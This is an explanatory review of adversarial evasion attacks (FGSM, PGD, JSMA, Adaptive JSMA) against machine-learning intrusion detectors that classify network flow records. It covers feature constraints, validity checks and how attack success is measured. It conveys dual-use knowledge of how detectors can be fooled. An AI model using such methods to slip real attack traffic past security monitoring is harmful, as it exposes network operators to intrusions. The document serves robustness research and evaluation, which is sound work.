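# Adversarial examples for tabular network traffic under feature constraints

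## Flow records, evasion and the constraints on a valid row

A network intrusion detection system monitors traffic and raises an alarm when it finds signs of an attack. Many of these systems work from flow records, without reading the packets' contents. A flow record is a table row that summarises the packets exchanged between two endpoints, with figures such as packet count, byte count and duration. A machine-learning classifier, trained on labelled rows, marks each new row as benign or malicious.

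An adversarial example is an input altered so that the classifier gives the wrong label. Researchers developed the standard methods for finding such inputs on images, where almost any small change to the pixels leaves another possible image. The numbers in a flow record, however, come from counting and timing the same packets, so changing one usually means changing others. An algorithm that ignores this tests the detector on rows that no network could produce, which may make the detector look weaker than it is.

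### From packets to a labelled row

*RFC 7011* (Claise, Trammell and Aitken, 2013), the internet standard for exporting flow data, defines a flow as a set of packets that pass an observation point during some time interval and share certain properties. Traditionally, these are the source and destination addresses, the source and destination ports, and the transport protocol. Together they identify one direction of a conversation. Intrusion detection datasets often join the two directions in a single row, with separate figures for forward packets and backward packets (the replies). A metering process reads the packet headers, timestamps them, assigns each packet to its flow and updates that flow's record until the flow expires.

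Take an invented flow of 10 packets that carry 6,000 bytes in 2 seconds. Three more features follow by division:

- mean packet size = 6,000 / 10 = 600 bytes
- bytes per second = 6,000 / 2 = 3,000
- packets per second = 10 / 2 = 5

Real records have many more timing and volume columns. The detector in *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Espindola, Santin and colleagues, 2026) used 49 features, 24 about timing and 25 about volume. Software extracted the features from packets and rescaled them, and a small neural network gave each row a score between 0 and 1. Rows that scored above 0.30 counted as malicious. At that threshold, the network caught 4,788 of 4,937 denial-of-service records. An attacker would need to alter the 4,788 it caught to evade detection.

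### Evasion and the attacker's objective

Evasion is an attack on a model that has finished training. As Chernikova and Oprea (2019), in *FENCE*, describe it for security, the attacker starts from a malicious row and looks for a slightly modified version that the model labels benign. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the search its usual mathematical form:

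$$\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

Here $x$ is the original row, $y$ its true label, $\theta$ the model's parameters and $\delta$ the change. The loss $L$ grows as the model's output moves away from the true label. The set $S$ contains the changes the attacker may make, which in most studies means every $\delta$ no larger than some perturbation budget $\epsilon$.

Comparing the sizes of two perturbations requires a distance measure. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the three in common use. $L_0$ counts the features that changed, $L_2$ is Euclidean distance, and $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any one feature. Byte counts run into the thousands while durations may be fractions of a second, so studies usually rescale every feature, often to run from 0 to 1, before measuring distance.

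On images, these distances roughly approximate what a person would notice. People don't inspect flow records that way, and there is less agreement on which distance to use for tables. In *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains*, Sheatsley, McDaniel and colleagues (2020) argue for $L_0$ because an attacker on a network controls only some of the features. In *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021) suggest $L_\infty$ for continuous features and $L_2$ for a mixture of continuous and binary ones.

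Simonetto and colleagues also write out the requirement that the image attacks lack. An altered row succeeds only if

$$H(x+\delta) \neq H(x), \qquad \|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon, \qquad x+\delta \in \mathcal{X}_\Omega$$

where $H$ is the label the classifier gives, $p$ names the distance, $\Omega$ is a list of constraints and $\mathcal{X}_\Omega$ is the set of rows that meet them all. A row that passes the last test is a valid example. The word promises less than it seems to, since a study can check only the constraints that somebody wrote down. Chernikova and Oprea's notion of a feasible row is stricter: some raw data must exist from which the feature extraction would have computed it. A row can pass every check on a short list and still fail that.

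Attacks also depend on what the attacker knows. A white-box attack uses the model's internals, especially its gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes in each feature. A black-box attack uses only the model's outputs. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) rank attackers more finely, from one who has the training data, architecture and weights down to one who can only collect pairs of inputs and outputs. An attacker without the internals can still query the victim, train a surrogate model on its outputs, attack the surrogate and try the results on the victim. Current evaluations tend to mix these levels of access. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) transfers examples from a surrogate to every detector, runs white-box attacks on the two neural networks, and attacks the tree-based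 models, which have no useful gradient, by querying their scores.

### Four kinds of constraint

Some features are fixed because the attacker cannot control them. Sheatsley and colleagues give round-trip time as an example. In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, the attack may alter 42 features (the mutable ones), mostly the sizes, counts and timing of forward packets. It must not change the server's responses, the TCP flags, the protocol fields or the initial window sizes. A row that breaks this constraint might still describe valid traffic, but this attacker could not have caused it.

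Range constraints limit how small or large a feature's value can be. A byte count cannot be negative, and Sheatsley and colleagues require a TCP port to be between 1 and 65,535. For one botnet dataset, Simonetto and colleagues cap the packet size at 1,500 bytes. When the protocol sets no limit, researchers often take one from the data. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, for example, clips each value to the feature's range in the training set. This is convenient but may exclude valid flows, such as one longer than any in the training set.

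Each feature's type limits the values it can take. Packet counts are whole numbers and flags are 0 or 1. Categories such as the protocol are usually encoded as one-hot columns, with one column per option and a 1 in exactly one of them. *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks* (Grini, Taheri and colleagues, 2025) uses three such columns for TCP, UDP and ICMP and requires them to sum to 1. An attack that adds a small amount to all three breaks this constraint. Rounding may repair the row, but not if the attack has raised UDP to 1 and left TCP at 1.

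The last kind, relations among features, gives the most trouble. Some relations join categories: in Grini and colleagues' rules a TCP flow may carry services such as SSH or SMTP, while TFTP and SNMP belong to UDP. Others are arithmetic. Chernikova and Oprea list the ordering minimum ≤ average ≤ maximum, weighted sums that must equal a constant, and ratios of the form $x_i = x_j / x_k$, which covers mean packet size. Espindola and colleagues check eight relations in their records. In one, the variance of packet length must equal the square of its standard deviation. Another applies to flows without backward packets, where 13 statistics about the backward direction must all be zero. (Simonetto and colleagues go further and supply a small formal language for writing such rules.)

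Even an attack that only mixes genuine rows can produce inconsistent ratios. Averaging the invented flow (10 packets, 6,000 bytes) with a flow of 30 packets and 30,000 bytes gives a row with 20 packets and 18,000 bytes. That row lists a mean packet size of 800 bytes, halfway between 600 and 1,000, but 18,000 / 20 is 900. *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (2026) uses a similar method, moving the mutable features of each malicious row towards the average benign row. Some features are held fixed, but according to the paper, its constraints do not guarantee a flow that a real attacker could send.

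### One change to the invented flow

If the byte count rises by 10%, from 6,000 to 6,600, while the flow still has 10 packets and lasts 2 seconds, mean packet size must rise to 660 bytes and bytes per second to 3,300. Packets per second stays at 5. If the record also lists a maximum packet size of 640 bytes, that value must rise to at least 660, because a mean cannot exceed the maximum. If packets are limited to 1,500 bytes, the byte count for ten packets cannot exceed 15,000.

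Now suppose an algorithm changes the packet count to 10.4. A metering process counts whole packets, so it can record 10 or 11 but not 10.4. Rounding to 10 undoes the change, while rounding to 11 lowers the mean packet size to about 545 bytes, given the total of 6,000 bytes, and raises the rate to 5.5 packets per second. If the algorithm computes the mean from 10.4 packets and only then rounds the count, the row keeps a mean of 577 bytes, which is wrong for either whole number.

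The relations between features also affect how much an attack can change within a given budget. Suppose the six features are rescaled from these ranges, all starting at zero: 40 packets, 60,000 bytes, 20 seconds, a mean size of 1,500 bytes, 100,000 bytes per second and 50 packets per second. The extra 600 bytes then change the byte count by 0.01, but they also raise the mean size by 60 bytes, or 0.04, and bytes per second by 0.003. The total change is 3 in $L_0$, about 0.041 in $L_2$ and 0.04 in $L_\infty$. Under an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.01, an attack that ignores the relations can add 600 bytes, but one that satisfies them can add only 150, because the mean can rise by at most 15 bytes.

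### FGSM, PGD and JSMA

The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input once, keeps only the signs, and moves every feature by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$$

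Goodfellow and colleagues explain its strength by adding up. In a linear model with $n$ features and weights of average size $m$, the output shifts by $\epsilon m n$, so many tiny changes make a large one. That is precisely the trouble for a flow record, since the method moves every column that has a nonzero gradient and pays no attention to the others when it does so. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and one plausible pattern of signs, the invented flow comes out like this:

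| Feature | Original | After one FGSM step | Value implied by the new totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packets | 10 | 10.4 | must be whole |
| Bytes | 6,000 | 6,600 | |
| Duration (seconds) | 2 | 1.8 | |
| Mean packet size (bytes) | 600 | 585 | 634.6 |
| Bytes per second | 3,000 | 2,000 | 3,666.7 |
| Packets per second | 5 | 5.5 | 5.8 |

All three derived features disagree with the totals, and two of them have moved in the wrong direction. Rounding the packet count back to 10 does not help, because the implied mean then becomes 660.

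Projected gradient descent, PGD, repeats the FGSM step at a smaller size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient each time. In Mądry and colleagues' formula,

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\right)$$

the symbol $\Pi$ stands for projection, which moves a point that has strayed outside the allowed set back into it. FGSM amounts to a single step of this. Because PGD can correct its course it is usually the stronger attack, provided someone sets it up well: in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) PGD with a small step did worse than FGSM on network data, and the gap closed only at steps of 0.05 and above. For an $L_\infty$ budget the projection just clips each feature to within $\epsilon$ of its original value. It would hold the invented flow's packet count between 9.6 and 10.4, and 10 is the only whole number in that interval. Nothing in the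 projection compares one column with another, so the mean and the rates drift from their totals much as they do under FGSM.

Papernot and colleagues' Jacobian-based saliency map attack, JSMA, works under $L_0$ and tries to change few features. It first computes how each output of the network responds to each input feature. From these derivatives it builds a saliency map, a score for every feature. When the attack works by raising values, the score of feature $i$ for a target label $t$ is

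$$\frac{\partial F_t}{\partial x_i}\left|\sum_{j \neq t}\frac{\partial F_j}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

and it drops to zero if raising the feature would lower the output for the target or raise the sum of the others. The algorithm changes the highest-scoring feature by a set amount, recomputes everything and repeats, until the label flips or the number of changed features reaches its limit. On handwritten digits in 2015 it needed to change about 4% of the pixels on average. Ten years later Grini and colleagues compared seven attacks on network data and judged JSMA the most practical of them, because it touches so few features.

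Changing only a few features does not guarantee a valid row. Suppose JSMA identifies bytes per second as the most influential feature and raises it from 3,000 to 4,000. The row still lists 6,000 bytes over 2 seconds, which gives a rate of 3,000. Any valid change to this six-column flow alters at least three columns. Changing bytes, packets or duration alone requires changing two quotients as well, while scaling all three totals by the same factor preserves the quotients but still changes three columns. An $L_0$ limit of one or two therefore rules out every valid example, even though JSMA's output may still count as a success. Invalid examples are common enough to distort results, making up as much as 80.3% of the examples in tests by Grini and colleagues.

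### Counting successes

Suppose a detector flags 90 of 100 malicious rows. An attack alters those 90, and for 60 of them it finds a row within budget that the detector labels benign. Only 18 of the 60 meet every constraint. The valid success rate is the share of attacked rows for which the attack finds a valid, misclassified example within budget, here 18 / 90 = 20%. Robust accuracy is accuracy under attack, with invalid examples counted as failures of the attack. The detector still correctly classifies 90 − 18 = 72 of the 100 rows, so its robust accuracy is 72%. Without the validity check, the success rate would be 67% and the accuracy 30%.

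Researchers increasingly count invalid flows as failed evasions. *NetGuise* (2026), a paper on disguising traffic from a censor's classifier, does so unless it states otherwise. The denominator used for the success rate still varies between papers. Espindola and colleagues divide by the 4,788 records their detector initially caught, not by all 4,937, and report validity separately from the success rate.

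Separate misclassification and validity rates give little information about how many rows are both misclassified and valid. If 45 of the 90 altered rows fool the detector but are invalid, and the other 45 are valid but still flagged, both rates are 50% but the valid success rate is zero. In 2021, Simonetto and colleagues ran an existing attack that did not account for the constraints against a random forest trained on botnet traffic. It found valid rows within budget for 79.36% of the originals and misclassified rows for 13.02%, but no row that was both. An attack that tries many candidates for each original could even score 100% on both measures without finding a row that is both valid and misclassified.

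Robust accuracy is also only an upper bound on robustness, and a weak attack inflates it, because a search can miss adversarial examples that exist. Carlini and Wagner make this point about attacks in general, but it is particularly relevant to constrained tests. When attack success collapses after the constraints are added, valid adversarial examples may be rare, or the algorithm may be bad at finding them.

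### The datasets

Three old datasets supply much of the evidence. NSL-KDD is a cleaned version of the KDD'99 data, in which Tavallaee, Lu and colleagues (2009) found a huge number of redundant records. Its traffic comes from nine weeks of synthetic network activity in a 1998 DARPA evaluation. fkie-cad, which publishes notes on security datasets, advises using it "with reservations, if at all". The University of New Brunswick (UNB), which publishes NSL-KDD, concedes that it may not represent real networks perfectly.

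The University of New South Wales (UNSW) released UNSW-NB15 in 2015. It mixes normal traffic with nine types of synthetic attack, and has 2,540,044 records and 49 features, including addresses, byte counts and timings. Both datasets are still in use. For example, *PLAA* (2026), a paper on packet-level attacks, covers NSL-KDD and a variant of UNSW-NB15.

CTU-13 contains legitimate and botnet traffic from the CTU University campus. Studies of constrained attacks mostly use a version that Chernikova and Oprea had engineered by 2019, in which each row combines data from many connections. Simonetto and colleagues count 324 features in that version that the attacker cannot change and 360 relations among features, 34 of them non-linear.

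## How often ordinary attacks produce impossible flow records

After one FGSM step, all three derived features of the invented flow disagreed with their totals. Espindola and colleagues measured how often this happens on the benchmark dataset UNSW-NB15. They attacked their detector using the 4,788 denial-of-service records it had caught, then checked every altered record for contradictions.

### Eight checks on a record

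The detector is a neural network with three hidden layers of 100 units each. Both attacks, FGSM and PGD, were white-box, and each was run in three scopes: timing features only, volume features only, and mixed, which changed both. The $L_\infty$ budgets ranged from 0.00001 to 0.1 on rescaled features. PGD took 30 steps, each a thirtieth of the budget, without restarts. FGSM was set to lengthen its step by the same increments until the label flipped or the step reached the full budget.

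After each attack, Espindola and colleagues converted the rows back to their original units and applied these checks:

- The record stores the flow's total bytes in two columns, and they must agree.
- It also stores the forward bytes twice, with the same requirement.
- So too for the backward bytes.
- The variance of packet length must equal the square of its standard deviation.
- Over the whole flow, the mean packet length must lie between the minimum and the maximum.
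- The same ordering must hold among forward packets.
- It must hold among backward packets as well, if the original flow had any.
- If the original flow had none, 13 statistics about the backward direction must stay at zero.

Only one of the last two checks can apply to any record, so each record is tested against seven. A check fails when the mismatch exceeds 0.001 plus a hundred-thousandth of the largest value involved, to allow for rounding error. All 4,937 original records passed.

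An attack on the volume features almost inevitably produces an impossible record. Suppose an invented record has packet lengths with a standard deviation of 100 bytes and a variance of 10,000, and the two columns range from 0 to 750 and from 0 to 562,500. If both columns are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, an upward step of 0.01 in each raises the standard deviation to 107.5 and the variance to 15,625. The record is now impossible, even though both columns moved in the same direction by the same rescaled amount, because a standard deviation of 107.5 requires a variance of about 11,556.

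### What remains of the evasions

At the largest budget, 0.1, the attacks looked strong by the usual measure. The last two columns below are derived by subtracting the contradictory evasions from all evasions, then dividing the remainder by 4,788.

| Features changed | Attack | Evasions | Records with a new violation, of all 4,788 | Evasions with a new violation | Evasions left (derived) | Valid success rate (derived) |
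|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | FGSM | 2,942 (61.45%) | 141 | 58 | 2,884 | 60.2% |
| Timing | PGD | 2,872 (59.98%) | 1,711 | 1,618 | 1,254 | 26.2% |
| Volume | FGSM | 3,467 (72.41%) | 4,567 | 3,422 | 45 | 0.9% |
| Volume | PGD | 3,895 (81.35%) | 4,594 | 3,894 | 1 | 0.02% |
| Mixed | FGSM | 2,910 (60.78%) | 4,570 | 2,867 | 43 | 0.9% |
| Mixed | PGD | 3,871 (80.85%) | 4,577 | 3,865 | 6 | 0.1% |

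Volume PGD, the most successful attack in the table, produces 3,895 evasions, but only one is a valid flow record. Under this attack, the detector's robust accuracy on the full set of 4,937 records is 97.0% if only the valid evasion counts and 18.1% if every evasion counts (again derived).

A longer list of checks could remove more rows, and researchers who learn constraints from data get different violation rates. The results also come from one trained network, one type of attack traffic and a single PGD run per setting.

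### Why timing looks less constrained

The list of checks can explain why timing FGSM keeps 2,884 of its 2,942 evasions. Seven of the eight checks concern only byte totals and packet lengths, which a timing attack leaves alone. The eighth, the rule about flows without backward packets, accounts for every violation that the timing attacks introduced. A timing attack on a flow with backward packets therefore cannot fail the audit, however it alters the timing, so the result does not show that an attacker can alter timing almost freely.

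The checks omit some relations they could have covered. The inputs include the sum, mean, maximum and standard deviation of the gaps between backward packets, but no check ensures that the mean gap is no larger than the maximum gap, although packet lengths get this check. The checks also don't compare the backward byte rate with the bytes and time used to calculate it. The 60.2% in the table is therefore best read as the success rate of an almost unfiltered attack.

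Of the two timing attacks, PGD broke the zero rule in 1,711 records and FGSM in only 141. Espindola and colleagues report this gap but don't explain it. Part of the reason may be that PGD takes 30 steps, which give it more chances to push a zero upwards.

A second measurement in the same audit gives more reason to distrust the timing rows. For every pair of features, Espindola and colleagues computed the Pearson correlation (a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely two features follow a straight line) across records before and after the attack. They averaged the absolute changes and counted how many of the 219 pairs with an original correlation of at least 0.5 in absolute value changed sign. For comparison, they altered the packets themselves, in timing, length or both, and extracted new flow records from the altered packets.

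| Features changed | FGSM, budget 0.1 | PGD, budget 0.1 | Altered packets, factor 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | 0.1998 (66 reversals) | 0.2142 (60) | 0.0160 (0) |
| Volume | 0.0677 (0) | 0.0628 (0) | 0.0165 (0) |
| Mixed | 0.2859 (65) | 0.2668 (63) | 0.0344 (0) |

Timing FGSM reversed 66 of the 219 strong correlations, although almost all its evasions passed the checks, while volume PGD reversed none and almost all its evasions failed them. A correlation describes a whole set of records, so a changed correlation does not make any single row impossible. But reversals on this scale suggest that the timing attacks broke relationships the checks did not cover. The success rate does not track these changes either, since volume and mixed PGD evade at almost the same rate but the mixed attack shifts the correlations more than four times as much. Raising the mixed FGSM budget beyond 0.05 changed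 the correlations further while the number of evasions fell.

Every record extracted from the altered packets passed the checks at all three strengths tested (factors of 10, 50 and 100), so the checks raised no false alarms on modified traffic. The extraction software computes both byte totals from the same packets, so they agree whatever happens to those packets. This result is little evidence about evasion. Changing timestamps can regroup packets into different flows, which prevented Espindola and colleagues from matching each new record to its original and computing a success rate. The factors also measure something different from the budget $\epsilon$, so comparing the size of a factor of 100 with a budget of 0.1 isn't useful. Comparing the two kinds of alteration shows only that altering traffic before extraction did not produce the contradictions that altering the finished row did.

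### A filter for categories

Grini and colleagues ran a wider set of attacks on the older NSL-KDD dataset and removed invalid rows afterwards. Their target was a neural network with hidden layers of 512, 256 and 64 units, and they altered only malicious rows. Besides FGSM, PGD and JSMA, they used:

- BIM, an iterated form of FGSM
- DeepFool, which heads for the nearest decision boundary
- Carlini and Wagner's attack, which looks for the smallest change that works
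- ZOO, which estimates gradients from the model's outputs

The filter removed up to 80.3% of the adversarial examples as invalid, and the severity of most attacks fell by 52.49% to 99.84% as a result. Grini and colleagues give no formula for severity, so these figures are harder to compare with the valid success rates above. The reductions may be in percentage points, because they subtract one percentage from the other when they discuss attacks on other models.

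The filter's published pseudocode converts the protocol columns and the binary features to whole numbers. It then keeps a row only if TCP is 1 and UDP and ICMP are 0, every binary feature is 0 or 1, and the row has a service and a connection flag that TCP allows. This discards all UDP and ICMP rows, including any valid ones. The filter checks only categories and never compares bytes, packets and duration, although the paper discusses all three under numerical dependencies. A TCP row would therefore pass even if its byte count and packet count could not both be right.

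How the filter converts values to whole numbers could greatly affect the share of examples counted as invalid. The paper's text describes rounding to the nearest integer, but the pseudocode casts to an integer, which in Python drops the decimals. Suppose FGSM has lowered the TCP column from 1 to 0.95. Rounding restores it to 1 and the row can stay, but dropping the decimals turns it into 0 and the filter removes the row. If the experiments dropped the decimals, the filter itself made some of the examples invalid, and the reported 80.3% could be too high. It could also be too low, because the filter doesn't check arithmetic relations.

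Grini and colleagues also tried the altered rows on models other than the one they had attacked. These are some of the severities before and after filtering, in percent:

| Target | FGSM | PGD | JSMA | Carlini and Wagner's attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 42.11 → 4.18 | 48.03 → 4.27 | 41.61 → 4.27 | 39.20 → 31.39 |
| k-nearest neighbours | 35.77 → 0.76 | 38.42 → 0.85 | 35.39 → 44.13 | 35.29 → 25.75 |
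| Convolutional network | 23.19 → 0.07 | 54.38 → 0.16 | 23.83 → 9.98 | 8.53 → 1.92 |

FGSM and PGD, which change nearly every column, lose almost all their severity after filtering. Carlini and Wagner's attack has the lowest rate of invalid examples and keeps most of its severity against the first two models. One entry, JSMA against k-nearest neighbours, rises from 35.39% to 44.13%. Removing rows cannot create new successes, so either the second percentage covers only the remaining rows, or converting the binary columns changed some predictions. In both cases, the "after filtering" figure is not simply the original successes minus the invalid ones.

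The model used to generate the examples also mattered. When Grini and colleagues attacked a convolutional network directly, PGD, FGSM, BIM and DeepFool produced no valid examples. They take this as a sign that complex models are more robust under constraints. They may be right, but the result is equally consistent with the network's gradients pointing towards changes in protocol and flag columns, which nothing in the four attacks prevented.

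### Distorted traffic and missing packets

A row can also be free of contradictions and still be useless to an attacker. In *A Critique on the (Mis)Use of Feature-Space Attacks for Adversarial Machine Learning*, Catillo, Pecchia and colleagues (2025) applied two popular attacks to normal and denial-of-service traffic. They suggest that the resulting misclassifications may occur because the attacks distort the traffic classes, rather than because the detector is weak. If an attack rewrites a denial-of-service row until it no longer describes a denial of service, the label "benign" may well be correct. They call their results an initial warning and advise extreme caution in drawing lessons about robustness, training or defence from such attacks.

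*Similarity Is Not Enough*, a follow-up by Catillo, Pecchia and Villano (2026), also examines altered traffic features. Espindola and colleagues cite it for the finding that misclassification can occur alongside contradictions among those features, which their own audit counts. None of their checks could detect the fault described in the 2025 critique, because a row for harmless traffic satisfies all of them.

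Slowloris attacks a web server by opening many connections and holding them open for as long as possible. *SoK* (2023), a survey of realistic attacks on intrusion detectors, presents three altered versions of a Slowloris flow. All three may fool a classifier, but only one is still harmful. A flow that closes its connection early may have a consistent duration, packet count and rate, but it no longer ties up the server.

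An adversarial example that fools a detector as a row of features can fail once it is converted into packets. In *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026), FGSM examples lost some or all of their adversarial effect after they were written to a packet capture file and the features were extracted again. The target was an autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct its input. The extracted features were the times between packets, which Espindola and colleagues' checks barely constrain. The loss may be partly due to how the experiment converted numbers into packets, so it does not prove that no suitable packets exist.

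These feature-space attacks may also miss rows that real traffic can produce. Verkerken, D'hooge and Volckaert (2026) examined how a tiny change on the attacker's own host can drastically alter the features, and argue for reassessing how secure these detectors are. A budget of 0.1 per feature keeps the search close to the original row, but an attacker who changes a setting on a computer has no such limit.

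### Filtering afterwards or enforcing during the attack

Researchers can filter out impossible flow records after an attack finishes, or they can use an attack algorithm that enforces the constraints as it searches, for example by recalculating the mean packet size whenever it changes the packet count. The two methods can lead to opposite conclusions about the same detector.

Suppose a detector uses only mean packet size and flags the invented flow because its mean is above 560 bytes. With the ranges given earlier and a budget of 0.04, FGSM lowers the mean from 600 to 540 and changes nothing else, since the other gradients are zero. The new row evades detection, but 6,000 bytes in 10 packets still average 600, so a filter rejects it and the valid success rate is zero. Sending the same 6,000 bytes in 11 packets would give a consistent row that also evades detection. Its mean is 545 bytes,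 its rate is 5.5 packets per second, and its largest rescaled change is 0.036, which is within the budget.

The number of evasions that survive a filter is therefore a lower bound on what a constrained attack could achieve. For volume changes, Espindola and colleagues' figures show that at least 45 of the 4,788 records have an evading row that passes the checks, but they don't give an upper bound. A better search doesn't help if it ignores the constraints. PGD found 428 more volume evasions than FGSM, but only one of PGD's passed the checks, compared with 45 of FGSM's.

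*Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* tested both approaches on the same detectors, using a corrected release of CIC-IDS2017, a widely used benchmark with five days of traffic. It checked eight identities, such as bytes per second = total bytes / duration, all of which held in every original test flow. After attacks with budgets of 0.05 and up, the violation rate, averaged over the identities, was between 74% and 93%. These rates were measured after a projection that rounded the counts and put each minimum, mean and maximum in order.

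A filter would have discarded most of these rows and made the detectors look safer. The paper instead repeated the attacks with repair, recalculating every identity after each step. One attack, SimBA, is a black-box search that moves one feature at a time up or down by the full budget and keeps the change if the detector's score falls. At a budget of 0.5, SimBA cut a convolutional network's detection rate to 18.7% without repair and 20.7% with it. For a transformer, the rates were 66.7% and 65.6%. Neither difference was statistically significant over five training runs. With repair, nearly four-fifths of the altered flows still evaded the convolutional network while satisfying all eight identities.

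A budget of 0.5 allows a typical feature to grow about fivefold, and the paper treats it as a stress test. At budgets up to 0.2, repair raised the convolutional network's worst result from 90.9% to 94.3% and lowered the transformer's from 94.6% to 93.2%, so it did not consistently weaken the attacks. According to the paper, repaired rows may still not correspond to any packet sequence. Some of the features the attacker is allowed to change, such as bytes per second for the whole flow, depend partly on the victim's replies.

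An upper bound requires an exhaustive search. For two detectors built from many decision trees, a random forest and XGBoost, the same paper expressed evasion as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem that can be solved exactly. The solver searched for any row within the budget that would score below the detection threshold while keeping counts whole and the minimum, mean and maximum in order. At a budget of 0.2, it proved that no such row existed for at least 99.8% of the sampled flows with the random forest and 100.0% (to one decimal place) with XGBoost. The program omitted the eight identities, but adding them could only shrink the set of allowed rows, so the proof also covers every attack within that budget that satisfies them.

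## Keeping protocol, service and flags consistent: the Adaptive JSMA

JSMA changes few features, but it can still give a UDP record a service that runs only over TCP. Sheatsley and colleagues modified the attack in 2020 to prevent this. Their Adaptive JSMA adjusts a record's protocol, service and flags together while it searches. It found adversarial examples for more than 95% of the records it attacked, and they concluded that the constraints on network data do not make a detector more robust. *Adversarial Examples for Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, the 2022 journal version by Sheatsley, Papernot and colleagues, has the same algorithm, main figures and conclusion.

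### Primary and secondary features

A primary feature is one whose value limits the values that other features can take. The features it limits are secondary. Sheatsley and colleagues use the transport protocol as the primary feature, because it largely determines which services and connection flags can appear. They write each rule in this form:

$$\forall x \in \mathbb{X}: \; x_k \Rightarrow (x_1 \in Y_1) \wedge (x_2 \in Y_2) \wedge \dots \wedge (x_n \in Y_n)$$

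Here $\mathbb{X}$ is the dataset, $k$ is a primary feature such as TCP, and $Y_i$ is the set of values that feature $i$ may take when $k$ is present. The range for TCP ports given earlier is a simple example.

The algorithm allows a feature for a protocol if at least one training record contains both. Flags that describe TCP packets are 1 in some TCP records and 0 in all non-TCP records, so the algorithm allows them only for TCP. This avoids writing the rules by hand but makes them depend on the training data. A single faulty record can lead the algorithm to allow an impossible combination, and it forbids any legal combination that never occurs in the training set. Sheatsley and colleagues acknowledge the second problem.

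On NSL-KDD, the procedure found 112 features allowed for TCP, 27 for UDP and 29 for ICMP, the protocol used for pings and network error messages. The detector has 123 input columns after one-hot encoding, so the rules let an attack change almost all of them in a TCP record, and most of the dataset's traffic is TCP.

Sheatsley and colleagues chose protocol as the primary feature by hand. To check this choice, they measured how strongly each group of features correlates with the rest. Timing features scored highest at first, but mainly because they correlate with one another. Protocols correlated with most features, which suggests that a program could identify primary features if it first removed near-duplicates.

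### Choosing a feature and a direction

The original JSMA either raises features or lowers them, depending on a setting fixed in advance. The adaptive version considers both directions at every step. Let $f_t$ be the network's output for the target label, here "benign". A feature $i$ is a candidate if

$$\left(\frac{\partial f_t}{\partial x_i} > 0 \text{ and } \sum_{j \neq t}\frac{\partial f_j}{\partial x_i} < 0\right) \text{ or } \left(\frac{\partial f_t}{\partial x_i} < 0 \text{ and } \sum_{j \neq t}\frac{\partial f_j}{\partial x_i} > 0\right)$$

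If the left condition holds, the attack raises the feature. If the right one holds, it lowers it. (Both versions of the paper print $f_t$ instead of $f_j$ in the last sum, evidently a misprint, since Papernot and colleagues give the correct form for JSMA.) The attack then scores the candidates as JSMA does and picks the highest. With some invented numbers:

| Feature | Response of the benign output | Summed response of the other outputs | Decision | Score |
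|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service = IRC | +0.8 | −0.5 | raise | 0.40 |
| Duration | −0.3 | +0.6 | lower | 0.18 |
| Recent connections | +0.4 | +0.2 | reject | none |

The attack switches on the feature for IRC, an old chat service. If IRC were unavailable, the attack would shorten the duration instead, which a JSMA that can only raise feature values could not do.

The test excludes almost no features if the outputs are the network's final probabilities. These sum to 1, so any change that raises the benign probability lowers the sum of the others by the same amount, and every feature with a nonzero derivative passes. Papernot and colleagues avoided this problem by taking the derivatives one layer earlier, where the outputs need not sum to 1.

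Sheatsley and colleagues report that choosing the direction improved JSMA's success rate, but they don't say by how much. Wiyatno and Xu (2018), in *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack*, had already built a version for images that chooses both the direction and the target label. In one set of tests on handwritten digits, it changed 14.1 pixels on average, compared with 17.9 for a JSMA that only raised values and 16.9 for one that only lowered them. On small colour photographs, however, it changed more pixels than the raising-only version, 19.1 compared with 15.5. JSMA takes the step that looks best at each point, so having more steps to choose from doesn't guarantee that it will change fewer pixels overall.

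### Resolving the constraints

After choosing a feature, the attack checks which protocols allow it. There are four cases:

- The feature is itself a protocol, such as TCP. The algorithm switches the record to that protocol and drops every feature the protocol does not allow from the search.
- Only one protocol allows the feature. The algorithm switches the record to that protocol, if necessary, and narrows the search in the same way.
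- Some protocols allow the feature and others do not. If the current protocol allows it, the protocol stays. Otherwise, the algorithm switches to whichever compatible protocol has the highest saliency score.
- Every protocol allows the feature, so the protocol stays.

In the last three cases, the algorithm also removes the chosen feature from the search. When it switches a record's protocol, it zeroes every feature that the new protocol does not allow. All features left in the search are then compatible with the new protocol, so a record can change protocol at most once.

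Sheatsley and colleagues illustrate this with a UDP record whose service is TFTP, a simple file transfer service. The saliency map favours changing the service to FTP, which runs only over TCP. The table shows such a record, with invented values for the other features.

| Feature | Before | After | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service | TFTP | FTP | highest saliency score |
| Protocol | UDP | TCP | only TCP allows FTP |
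| Wrong fragments | 1 | 0 | TCP does not allow this feature |
| Connection flag | SF (normal) | SF (normal) | TCP allows it |
| Bytes sent | 500 | 500 | TCP allows any value |
| Duration (seconds) | 2 | 2 | TCP allows any value |

This one decision changes five input columns: two for the service, two for the protocol and one for the fragments. Sheatsley and colleagues count such automatic changes towards the $L_0$ distance, so the repair uses part of the budget.

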